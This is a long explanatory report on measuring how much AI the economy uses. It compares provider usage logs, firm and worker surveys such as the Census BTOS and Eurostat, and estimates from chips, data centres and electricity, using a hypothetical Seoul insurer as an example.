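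Statisticians also need a price index to turn spending into a quantity of AI, and the result depends heavily on which one they choose. If a firm's subscription software improves while the fee stays the same, the Working Group wants the improvement to count as a fall in price. But the US consumer price index for software, which according to Zhu follows individual products without this kind of adjustment, uses essentially the same method that missed most of the fall in AI prices.

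If spending on AI stayed flat for a year, Zhu's central estimate of the fall in prices would imply that the quantity of AI grew by 67%, with a confidence interval of 12% to 144%. *Measuring the AI economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that the AI sector's quality-adjusted output grew by more than 2,500% in each of 2024 and 2025. Sales didn't grow 26-fold in either year, so most of that increase must come from the estimated fall in prices.

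The adjustments are uncertain partly because there is no settled scale for capability. Zhu recalculated the price index without six tests that showed signs of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions during training. The ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated fall in prices became much smaller under two of three statistical methods. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on which model is better.

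The choice of unit matters here too, because Zhu's data show that the price of a token fell at constant capability but don't show that the price of a completed task did.

### AI already records its own use

In one respect, AI should be easier to track than robots, because a provider that bills by the token has to record how many tokens each customer uses. The largest providers are also few enough to survey. If their records were available, statisticians could measure intensity of use directly. The IFR has never been able to do this for robots, because nobody reports to it how much each robot is used.

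*Counting AI*, a proposal from the US think tank Brookings, would have providers report usage to a national index. The index would convert text, images and other output into a common unit, the "Normalized Token Equivalent", and break down the totals by industry and region. On this view, the data exist and the obstacle is access. Coyle and Poquiz also point out that private technology firms hold much of the most relevant data, and recommend that the firms share them with statistical agencies.

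This argument is mostly right about the volume of requests. Logs could cover all 182,000 of the insurer's requests, including the 6,000 that the insurer can't see. Logs of the 2,000 requests to the open-weight model would be the hardest to obtain, because only the insurer would have them, and it could delete them or never keep any.

In the invoice checks, the AI developer's customer is the accounting program's supplier, so an index based on customers would assign the 6,000 requests to the software industry instead of insurance. Robot statistics have a similar problem when a German integrator passes robots on to a Slovak car plant and they are counted in the wrong country. The AI index would also count the requests twice if both the supplier and the developer reported them. Statisticians could correct both errors with careful reporting rules, just as the IFR removes double counts.

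Even with access, someone would have to decide how to count, including how many tokens an image should equal. A thousand tokens from a weak model would also count the same as a thousand from a strong one unless the index adjusted for quality, and that adjustment would raise the same difficulty as price indices. Brookings recognises a version of this problem in GDP statistics, where a model can become twice as useful while its recorded cost stays flat.

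A provider's log also wouldn't show that 150,000 requests belonged to 10,000 claims, or whether a clerk read the summaries before the insurer refused to pay. The insurer could easily record both by attaching the claim number to each request and noting who made the final decision. But a firm has little reason to keep such records in a form that outsiders can use unless a customer, an auditor or a regulator asks for them.

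## How many firms and workers use AI, according to surveys?

Surveys count firms or workers, which statisticians already know how to do, and record whether each uses any AI, so they don't need to define a unit of AI. Survey estimates for the United States at the end of 2025 differed widely depending on what was measured. About 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and firms that used AI employed about 78% of the workforce. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares the surveys behind these figures.

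Published estimates of the share of firms using AI differ by more than a factor of ten, according to *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). Growth in AI use explains part of the range, since one of the lowest figures the paper cites, 3% of US firms, comes from a 2019 survey and one of the highest, 88% of organisations, comes from 2025. But estimates for the same year also differ. In 2025 the Institute of Directors, a British business group, found that 49% of businesses used AI, while a Bank of England panel put the share at 61% in the spring and 71% by the winter.

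### Who answers and what counts as a yes

The largest of these surveys is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). Every year the Bureau selects about 1.2 million businesses with employees and divides them into six groups. It sends a questionnaire to one group every two weeks, so each business receives one every 12 weeks. The survey covers most of the private economy but leaves out farms, religious organisations and government, according to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026).

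Taking part is voluntary, and in late 2025 only about 20,000 of the 200,000 businesses answered each time. The Bureau gives extra weight to answers from the states, industries and size classes that responded least. This weighting doesn't correct the results if businesses that answer online questionnaires are also quicker to use AI.

With 20,000 answers, the sampling error on a rate of 18% is only about half a percentage point either way. The results for large firms are much noisier, because only about 440 of those answers come from firms with 250 or more employees. In September 2025 the investment company Apollo published a chart of these data that seemed to show AI use falling at large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, redrew the chart a year later and found that AI use at large firms was at 40.7% and still rising, though by then the Bureau was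 asking a broader question.

The BTOS rate for all firms was 3.7% in September 2023 (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). It had reached 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied. The Census Bureau changed the question twice between those dates.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Bureau also sent the whole sample a longer set of questions, the AI supplement. It covered 15 business functions, such as marketing and human resources, and the tasks for which workers used AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyze the responses in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* and find that 18% of firms used AI in at least one function, most often in sales and marketing.

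Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates a yearly survey of enterprises with at least 10 employees. The survey lists eight technologies, such as speech and image recognition, and counts a firm as an AI user if it uses any of them for any purpose. The 2020 edition sampled almost 142,000 enterprises, according to the OECD's *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Firms*. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reports that 19.95% of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. National rates ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

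In November 2025, 1,032 senior executives answered questions about AI in the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty. They marked which of seven categories of technology their firms used. The list included robotics and autonomous vehicles, so a firm could count as an AI user without having any cognitive AI. The rate of AI use was 78% when any of the seven categories counted, but 54% when only text generation with large language models did.

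Yotzov and colleagues combined these American answers with those from similar panels in Britain, Germany and Australia, nearly 6,000 firms in all. They found that 69% of firms used AI. That average weights each country by its sample size, so Germany, with about 2,500 firms, counts for more than twice as much as the United States.

The Real-Time Population Survey asks workers instead of firms. Every quarter, 5,000 to 6,000 Americans answer its questions on generative AI, including whether they use it for their job. The survey names ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples.

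| Survey | Who answers | What the rate measures | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Someone at the firm | Share of US firms | 18% |
| BTOS AI supplement | Someone at the firm | Share of US firms | 18% |
| Eurostat | Someone at the firm | Share of EU firms with 10 or more employees | 20% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Share of US employment at firms that use AI | 78% |
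| Four-country executive survey | Senior executives | Average of four national rates | 69% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Share of US workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |

### How a change of wording nearly doubled the US rate

From September 2023, the BTOS asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The U.S. Census Bureau wanted to capture substantial uses, not simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. The Seoul insurer's claims tool would clearly have counted, since handling claims is part of the service, but the invoice checks in its accounts department arguably would not.

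The Bureau tests such questions in cognitive interviews, in which respondents explain how they arrived at their answers. Its *Cognitive Interviewing Protocol* for the AI questions has the interviewer ask what AI means to the respondent, which time period they considered, and whether they would need to check records or ask a colleague. Differences on any of these points could lead two similar firms to give different answers. The protocol also includes "core operation" as an alternative to "production of goods or provision of services", which suggests the Bureau was unsure how people would understand the phrase.

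On 17 November 2025, the Bureau changed its survey question about AI use, replacing "in producing goods or services" with "in any of its business functions", and the measured rate rose from about 10% to about 17%. A government shutdown had cancelled three rounds of the survey, so the last round with the old question and the first with the new one began eight weeks apart. The rate under the old question had risen by 3.9 percentage points over the previous year. At that pace, it would have risen by only about 0.6 points in eight weeks, so the new wording accounts for nearly all of the jump.

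The change also affected comparisons between industries. The rate rose by 10.6 percentage points in professional services and 7.5 in manufacturing, but manufacturers started from a much lower level. Allen's figures imply that professional firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report AI under the old question and less than three times as likely under the new one. The old question covered only AI used to produce goods or services, so it would count a consultant who drafts reports with AI but miss a manufacturer that uses AI only to write advertisements.

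The Census Bureau's new figures cannot be compared directly with those from 2023 to 2025 because it switched to a better question. *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, a blog post by the corporate card company Ramp, mentions a Census economist who opposed the change for this reason. Ramp supported the change because so much American work happens in back offices. The Bureau could have linked the two series by asking half of each group the old question for a few months, and 100,000 invitations per version should have been plenty.

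Less than a year later, the Bureau had to change the wording again because an executive order had renamed AI. From 19 October 2026, the survey question used the term "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called artificial intelligence. The share of firms answering yes barely changed, from 24.6% in the last round before the change to 24.2% and then 25.0%. The share answering "do not know" rose to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), from 10–11% in late 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase.

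### Do American or European firms use more AI?

Worker surveys find more AI use in the United States than in Europe, but firm surveys had seemed to show the opposite. To explain this, Bick, Blandin and colleagues used Eurostat's data in the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) to estimate how much AI use the old survey question for American firms had missed.

In Eurostat's survey, about 21% of the EU firms that use AI use it in production, 35% in marketing and sales, and 31% in organising business processes. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose was on average five times the share using it in production. In early 2025, about 7% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services. If the European ratio held in the United States, about 34% would have used AI for some purpose.

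When the Census Bureau started asking firms whether they used AI for any purpose, only 17% said they did. The gap between the predicted rate and this result is larger than it looks, because the share of firms using AI in production had risen to 10% by October 2025, and the same method would then predict that 45% used it for any purpose.

Bick and colleagues think the form of the question is a more likely reason for the difference between the American and European figures than the exclusion of small firms. A manager who says no when asked about "AI" may say yes on seeing speech recognition in a list, and the two BTOS supplements, which asked more detailed questions, also found higher rates. The American question also covers only the previous two weeks, so a firm that uses AI once a quarter will usually answer no. Eurostat leaves out businesses with fewer than 10 employees, but Bick and colleagues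 found that leaving them out of the American figures had little effect.

The prediction may also be too high. European firms can report AI in marketing separately from AI in production. Until November 2025, American firms could only report AI in production, and some that used AI just for marketing probably counted it as production. If so, the 7% already included some of the wider use, and multiplying it by five exaggerated the total.

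These explanations are hard to separate without asking American firms Eurostat's question. Until someone does, the similar rates of 18% and 20% can't show whether American or European firms use AI more. These rates do undermine some early research that took the low BTOS rates as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms.

### How weighting changes the answer

In the headline BTOS rate, a bakery with three employees counts as much as a bank with 30,000. An employment-weighted rate weights each firm by its number of employees, so it measures the share of employees who work at firms that use AI. The two rates differ greatly because most firms are small but most employees work at large ones.

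The example below uses the shares of US firms and employment in Allen's note. It assumes that AI adoption rises from 17% among the smallest firms to 37% among the largest, close to what the Census Bureau found in the first half of 2026.

| Employees | Assumed adoption rate | Share of all firms | Points added to the firm rate | Share of all employment | Points added to the employment-weighted rate |
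|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 17% | 95% | 16.2 | 26.6% | 4.5 |
| 50–99 | 25% | 2.6% | 0.7 | 7.6% | 1.9 |
| 100–249 | 32% | 1.5% | 0.5 | 9.7% | 3.1 |
| 250 or more | 37% | 0.9% | 0.3 | 56.2% | 20.8 |
| Total | | 100% | about 18% | 100% | about 30% |

The AI adoption rate for the same set of firms can be 18% or 30%, depending on how the firms are weighted. Firms with 250 or more employees contribute almost nothing to the 18% figure but more than two-thirds of the 30% figure. Each group's contribution is its adoption rate multiplied by its share.

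The Census Bureau found the same pattern in its AI supplement, where 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. The weighted rate is slightly higher than in the example, probably because adoption keeps rising with firm size within the top group. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, adoption reached 50–60%.

Weighting firms by employment closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the BTOS (18%) and the executive survey (78%), although Allen thinks differences in the samples and in what each survey counts are the biggest reason for the gap. The Census Bureau published its employment-weighted rate, 32%, after Allen's note. In the example above, the weighted rate would reach only 66% even if every firm with 250 or more employees used AI. Most of the gap must therefore have other causes, such as the executive survey's longer list of technologies,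 what executives know about their firms, and which of them agree to take part.

Readers can also easily overlook how survey results are weighted. Yotzov and colleagues write that 78% of American firms use AI, but Allen identifies this as an employment-weighted rate. Without weights, 69.4% of the firms in the sample use AI. Even that figure doesn't represent American firms in general, because 27% of the firms in the sample have 250 or more employees, compared with 0.9% of all firms.

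### AI use that firms don't report

In the Census supplement, firms whose workers used AI for their tasks accounted for 41% of employment. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. These figures can hardly both be right, because every employee of those firms would have to use AI and nobody anywhere else could. Even the 35% of workers who had used it in the previous week would make up about six out of seven employees at those firms if they all worked there.

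The mismatch may arise partly because the Census survey leaves out government employees. Some workers may also exaggerate how much they use AI. But the most likely explanation is that people who answer for a firm don't know about much of its employees' AI use. The executives' figure fits the worker survey better. If 78% of people work at firms with AI and 41% use generative AI, roughly half the employees of those firms use it, which is plausible.

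Some respondents don't know whether their firm uses AI. The Census Bureau counts them in the total when calculating the adoption rate, so a "do not know" lowers the rate as much as a "no". In late 2025, about 18% of firms said yes and 10–11% didn't know. If the unsure firms used AI as often as the others, the true rate would be about 20%. If all of them used it, the rate would be 28% or 29%. Respondents who wrongly believe that nobody at their firm uses AI are a bigger problem, because their answers can't be distinguished from correct ones.

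Employees may also hide their use, a practice known as shadow AI. Surveys from 2023 and 2024 found that a fair amount of AI use at work happened without the knowledge or approval of managers or the IT department. Allen doubts that this still explains much of the disagreement between surveys, because executives now report so much AI use themselves. That argument is less convincing for the BTOS, whose respondents report far less AI use. At the Seoul insurer, employees with private chatbot accounts might disclose them in an anonymous survey, but not to the manager who fills in the firm's questionnaire.

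Firms know about some unofficial use. In the Census supplement, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used AI in a business function. So in at least 5% of firms, the respondent knew that workers used AI but didn't report any use by the business. A firm may consider these answers consistent if a few employees use a free chatbot and the company has never bought or approved one.

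Surveys of firms and workers both miss AI inside other software when neither the employees nor their manager know it is there. The worker survey's examples are all well-known products that people open on purpose, so an employee who clicks a button to draft replies in an email program may not think of it as generative AI. A list of technologies can remind some respondents of tools they have used, but it can't help them report a feature they have never noticed.

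### Do executives exaggerate?

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Allen suggests that it has changed direction for AI. When generative AI first became popular, companies worried about security, so managers and employees had reason to play down their use of it. Senior leaders may now feel pressure to show that they are using AI to make the company more efficient, which would raise the results of executive surveys.

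Some of the executives' other answers make widespread boasting about AI less likely. In the four-country survey, 28% said they didn't personally use AI in a typical working week, and 89% said it had made no difference to their firm's productivity over the past three years. Executives who wanted to look modern could have claimed otherwise. Still, it is easier to tick a box saying the firm uses AI than to claim a productivity gain that doesn't appear in the accounts.

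The central banks' panels have some protection against false answers. Executives in the American and British panels are unpaid, and staff check their identities and positions when they join. Paid online surveys of executives are much riskier. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which as many as 80% of respondents to such surveys were impostors.

They also compared their panels with official statistics and found that the executives' reports of sales and employment closely tracked the American and British economies over ten years. This is good evidence that the panels resemble the wider economy and that the executives know their firms' sales. It is weaker evidence that they report AI use accurately, because a finance director sees the sales figures every month but may never have seen a list of the firm's AI tools.

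Surveys like these are less likely to be gamed than a company's internal targets, because respondents gain nothing from a particular answer. That would change if governments used the answers to award subsidies or enforce rules. For example, a firm that wanted an AI subsidy could use a chatbot once and truthfully report that it uses AI.

### How much AI the users use

In the November 2025 Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of American workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week.

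Surveys agree fairly well on what share of AI users use it daily. The 12% of workers who use generative AI daily make up about 29% of all workers who use it, and another national survey, from December 2025, put that share at 33%. A Gallup poll found that 8% of all workers used AI daily in mid-2025, a lower figure that the earlier date may explain. People probably find it easier to say whether they use something every day than whether an occasional experiment counts as using it.

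Hours of use are harder to measure. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives to choose between no use, up to one hour a week, one to five hours, and more than five. They assigned a number of hours to each answer and got an average of 1.5 hours a week. This method works well enough while most people are light users, but the top category has no upper limit. About 7% of the executives chose it, so assigning each of them ten more hours would raise the average by 0.7 hours.

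The Census supplement instead measured how many of the 15 business functions each firm used AI in. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer. This shows how far AI has spread within a firm, but a single function can account for most of the activity, as claims handling does at the insurer.

None of these measures captures software that runs without a person, such as the insurer's claims tool. The insurer would have reported using AI even before it installed the tool, because its employees already used a chatbot. As more firms use AI, the adoption rate becomes a poorer measure of growth in use. The rate may level off because AI has stopped spreading to new firms, even while existing users give it ten times as much work.

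Surveys have only begun to measure how much work firms delegate to AI. In the Census supplement, 66% of firms that used AI said they used it only to augment tasks, meaning that it helped workers do the tasks but did not do the tasks for them. But an insurer whose claims handler approves 300 AI recommendations a day could truthfully give the same answer.

### What only surveys can find out

Surveys can include people and firms that don't use AI, whereas a developer's records cover only its customers. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that card-spending data put the share of US businesses paying for AI above half by September 2026, but those data can't show why the rest don't pay. The Census supplement asked non-users for their reasons. A ministry deciding whether to offer training or better internet connections needs those answers more than a precise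 count of users.

Surveys also cover AI from every supplier. An employee can report using a private account, and a firm can report running an open-weight model on its own server, even though no developer or bank could connect that use to the firm. Respondents can report AI they didn't buy, but they have to know about it and be willing to mention it.

Researchers can also ask about effects and expectations. Firms in the BTOS have twice reported how AI had affected their total employment in the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% said it had increased employment, 2.0% said it had decreased it and 95.7% reported no change, according to Tabarrok. The answers had been similar two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. The figures reflect the firms' own judgements, and a manager may not realise that the company would have created a job without AI. But payroll records can't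 show why a firm did or didn't hire someone.

Executives and workers also disagree about how AI will affect employment. American executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 1.2% over three years, while American employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. At least one group will be wrong, but a labour ministry can learn from the gap that many workers aren't preparing for the cuts their managers expect.

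Firms' expectations about their own AI use have become fairly accurate. A 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, described by TechInformed, compared the share of firms that expected to use AI within six months with the share that reported using it when that time had passed. In late 2023, AI use grew much less than firms had expected. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. Both figures come from the BTOS, so a firm that overlooks the AI in its accounting program would do so both times, but the comparison suggests that firms mean something consistent by their answers.

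Finally, surveys can provide all this with little loss of privacy. The Census Bureau can find out whether a firm uses AI in marketing without seeing a prompt, a customer's medical record or an employee's name. It rounds its counts of respondents and withholds results that might identify a business, much as the IFR hides figures based on too few robot suppliers.

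## What can chips, data centres and electricity reveal about AI use?

Surveys miss AI use that nobody at the firm has noticed, but every request to an AI model uses a chip and some electricity. Chips share most of the features that make robots easy to count. They are physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, a few companies design most of them, and most sit in large buildings that are hard to hide. Data on chips give a fair idea of how much AI the world could run, but are a much poorer guide to how much work AI does.

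### How many AI chips there are

Nobody collects sales reports from chip companies as the IFR does from robot suppliers. The nearest substitute is *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI. Chip companies don't consistently disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from earnings reports, prices, analysts' estimates and news coverage. The database covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For most of its estimates, the top of the 90% confidence interval is about twice the bottom.

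Unlike the IFR, Epoch AI adjusts for what each machine can do. It converts chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, by comparing how many 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The adjustment can make a large difference even within a few months. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

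Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI also found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Sales of AI computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year, so chips from the past four years make up 97% of all the AI computing power ever sold. This makes retirements much less of a problem than they are for robots. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, which so far hardly matters. The lifespan of a chip will matter more if sales level off.

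A bigger problem is that a chip may leave the factory long before it is used. Epoch AI assumes a lag of one quarter and estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. A longer lag would lower that estimate, and some data centres wait years for a grid connection.

### Data centres, electricity and spending

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation, uses satellites to track "AI factories", large data centres designed for AI. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that their capacity more than tripled in 18 months. The IEA's November 2026 outlook lists 93 large AI factories with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, according to Morales's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). For comparison, all the world's data centres drew about 55 gigawatts on average in 2025.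 Outsiders can also estimate the size of individual sites in China. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use about 1,000 by 2030, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). The IEA models the 2025 figure from server shipments and the electricity those servers use, rather than adding up meter readings, according to its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). The electricity figures are therefore a weak check on the chip figures, since both depend on what the industry ships. The four largest cloud and internet companies used 110 terawatt-hours in 2024, about a quarter of the total, but the IEA had to derive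 Amazon's share from figures on water.

Meter readings would be better. The utility has them for any site connected to the grid, and a government could require them at little cost. They would still include a lot of ordinary computing, such as storing photos and running websites. Electricity consumption grew 17% in 2025 across all data centres and 50% at those that focus on AI, so someone who watched only the total would miss most of the growth in AI.

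Capital spending is easier to find, because listed companies publish it in their accounts. The leading cloud companies have announced $715 billion for 2026, 75% more than in 2025. The IEA puts the cost of a cutting-edge AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including the chips, so that sum would pay for 14 to 18 gigawatts. But memory chips became about ten times as expensive between late 2024 and early 2026, so some of the extra money bought no extra capacity. Companies also build for the demand they expect in later years, which they can misjudge.

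Announced capacity is the least reliable of these figures. An announcement can help a developer attract investors, get tax breaks or secure a place in the queue for a grid connection before construction starts. In the Middle East, the announced gigawatt-scale data centres would have about ten times the region's installed data-centre capacity. Most gigawatt-scale projects worldwide are at a very early stage, and companies have recently cancelled many data centres in China.

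### From electricity to finished tasks

Suppose someone knows how much power a site draws and wants to know how many tasks its AI completes. The calculation is:

tasks per second = power in watts × share used for inference × output tokens per joule ÷ output tokens per task

The share of computing used for inference matters because the same chips can train models, test new ideas or answer customers. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The newsletter article *The IEA Weighs in* quotes the IEA's view that AI's energy use has already "shifted decisively from training to inference". Both may be right, since many companies that run AI models don't train any. But neither claim gives the share at a particular site.

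The number of tokens per joule depends on the model, the chips and how busy they are. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights that take up 500 gigabytes. For each token of an answer, the chips have to move all those weights from memory to the processors. They can write one token for each of several hundred users with the same move, so a busy rack is far more efficient than a quiet one. Suppose each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. In the simplest version of Epoch AI's calculation, a rack of 72 chips that serves B users at once produces:

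1,000 × B ÷ (0.869 + 0.0005 × B) output tokens per second

A rack's throughput is about 1,150 tokens a second with one user and about 667,000 with 869 users. Beyond that point, adding users doesn't increase throughput because the processors are fully occupied. Longer inputs lower the number of users needed to reach this limit, to about 130 with 25,000 tokens of input.

Epoch AI then adjusted its calculation to match 111 real tests of a similar model and applied it to the chips of Nvidia's newest generation sold by the end of 2025. Those chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, as in general use. With 128,000 tokens of input, which some AI agents need, they could produce only 500 million a second.

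These estimates can be roughly converted into energy. The chips represented 8 million H100-equivalents, or about 40% of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 8 million would draw 8.7 gigawatts and use between 0.44 and 17 joules per output token. A site that draws 100 megawatts and runs the same model on the same chips could therefore produce from 6 million to 230 million output tokens a second.

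A separate estimate falls within this range. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, puts a typical text query at around 0.3 watt-hours, or 1,080 joules. If the answer is 500 tokens long, that comes to about 2 joules per token.

Much of the 40-fold range comes from counting only output tokens. If input tokens count as well, the same site handles about 2.1 billion tokens a second with the shorter inputs and 740 million with the longer ones, a difference of less than threefold. But a count of all tokens is a worse guide to how much the AI produces, particularly for agents. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026) describes a coding agent that used 3.2 billion tokens for one person in eight weeks. Nearly all came from the agent rereading its own notes and earlier steps, and only around 0.4% were output.

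Tasks differ just as much. A standard request to an AI agent uses about 1.1 watt-hours, and one that involves reasoning uses about 50, according to IEA estimates in the Our World in Data article *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* Even a correct count of tasks wouldn't show what they were worth. At the Seoul insurer, writing a birthday message to a colleague and deciding to refuse a claim might take the same number of tokens.

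### How the uncertainty multiplies

The table applies the formula to a site with a capacity of 100 megawatts. The tokens per joule come from the calculation above, and the other ranges are assumptions. The site may draw less than its capacity because operators fill data centres with servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first, according to the IEA.

| Step | Low case | High case | Difference |
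|---|---|---|---|
| Power drawn | 50 MW | 100 MW | 2-fold |
| Share used for inference | 40% | 80% | 2-fold |
| Output tokens per joule | 0.057 | 2.3 | 40-fold |
| Output tokens per task | 5,000 | 500 | 10-fold |
| Tasks per second | 230 | 370,000 | 1,600-fold |

The full 1,600-fold range is too pessimistic because it assumes that all four errors push the result in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out. The usual way to combine independent errors is to take the logarithm of each factor, square the logarithms, add them, take the square root and convert the result back into a factor. This gives a range of about 86-fold.

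Better data on the hardware would barely narrow the range. Even if a meter showed exactly how much power the site drew and the operator disclosed exactly how much went to inference, the range would shrink only from 86-fold to 77-fold. The remaining uncertainty comes entirely from what users ask the AI to do. It may well be wider than 77-fold, because the errors in the last two steps probably aren't independent. Agents tend to read long inputs, which lowers the number of output tokens per joule, and to write more tokens per task.

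Comparing capacity with demand doesn't show how busy the chips are either. Epoch AI's rough estimates of demand range from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, while its estimates of capacity start at 500 million, so the chips could be mostly idle or unable to meet demand.

### Why the same computing does more work each year

Even if all these quantities were known for one year, they would soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, has been falling about 13-fold a year.

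Zhu's price index fell by only about 40% a year at constant capability, a less than twofold drop. The gap probably exists mainly because Zhu tracked list prices per token across the market, whereas the cost of a given score falls as soon as one cheaper model reaches it. The choice of test also makes a large difference. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems and 3.23-fold on another.

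Prices can also fall because a supplier accepts a lower profit, without any increase in how much a chip can do. The IEA avoids this problem by measuring energy instead of money. It found that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, so most of the fall in prices seems to come from real gains in efficiency.

If the cost per summary falls 13-fold in a year, a data centre that summarises a million documents a day could then summarise 13 million a day for the same money. But its customers may prefer to spend the savings on harder tasks. The IEA estimates that video generation, reasoning and agentic tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text. If each new task costs 1,000 times as much as a summary, the data centre will complete 13,000 a day. Its spending would be the same in both cases, and its electricity use might be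 too.

The H100-equivalent misses some of this improvement too. It is based on how fast a chip calculates, but chips also have to move data, and newer ones do this much better. After accounting for memory and the connections between chips, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power.

### Why legal compute thresholds say little about deployment

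Several laws already set computing thresholds for AI models, but these apply to training rather than use. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that AI chips perform. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds for frontier models at 10^26. According to Epoch AI, xAI trained Grok 4, released in 2025, with about 5 × 10^26 operations, more than either threshold.

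A threshold based on training computing is a sensible way to decide which developers must assess a model before release, because developers can estimate the amount in advance and the most capable models have generally needed the most computing. The threshold becomes less accurate as training gets more efficient, because developers can build equally capable models with less computing and stay under it.

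Training compute is a poor measure of deployment, even when the figure is exact. Answering a chatbot message takes roughly 10^14 operations, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Suppose a model is trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold, and answers 10 billion messages a day. Answering them takes another 10^26 operations every 100 days, none of which count towards the threshold. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is over the threshold even if nobody uses it.

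The AI Act has a criterion that is closer to deployment. The European Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk partly because of its reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. That threshold counts business users who have access to the model, whether or not they use it.

### Should cloud providers report what they rent out?

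Cloud providers could supply much of what outsiders now have to guess. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. To bill their customers, cloud providers have to record how many chips each one used, for how long and at which site. A quarterly questionnaire could collect chip-hours by the customer's country and industry, with separate figures for training and inference where the providers know the difference. A few dozen replies would cover a large part of the world's AI computing, without anyone having to read users' prompts.

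In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. A year later, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal.

Reports would also show who uses the chips that outsiders can't assign to anyone. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Google's AI lab, DeepMind, used between 1 million and 2.5 million. Epoch AI can't narrow that range because it doesn't know how Google divides its chips between the lab, cloud customers and its other AI products. Google presumably knows, but a rule that covered only rented chips wouldn't require it to report the split, so companies would also have to report their use of their own chips.

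Chips are often far from the people who use the AI, so cloud providers' reports on each site don't reliably show where it is used. Sorting the reports by customer doesn't solve the problem, because the customer is often an AI developer, and only the developer knows that the requests came from, for example, an insurer in Korea. Cloud reports could show how much computing each developer uses for inference, but the developers would have to provide the breakdown by country and industry.

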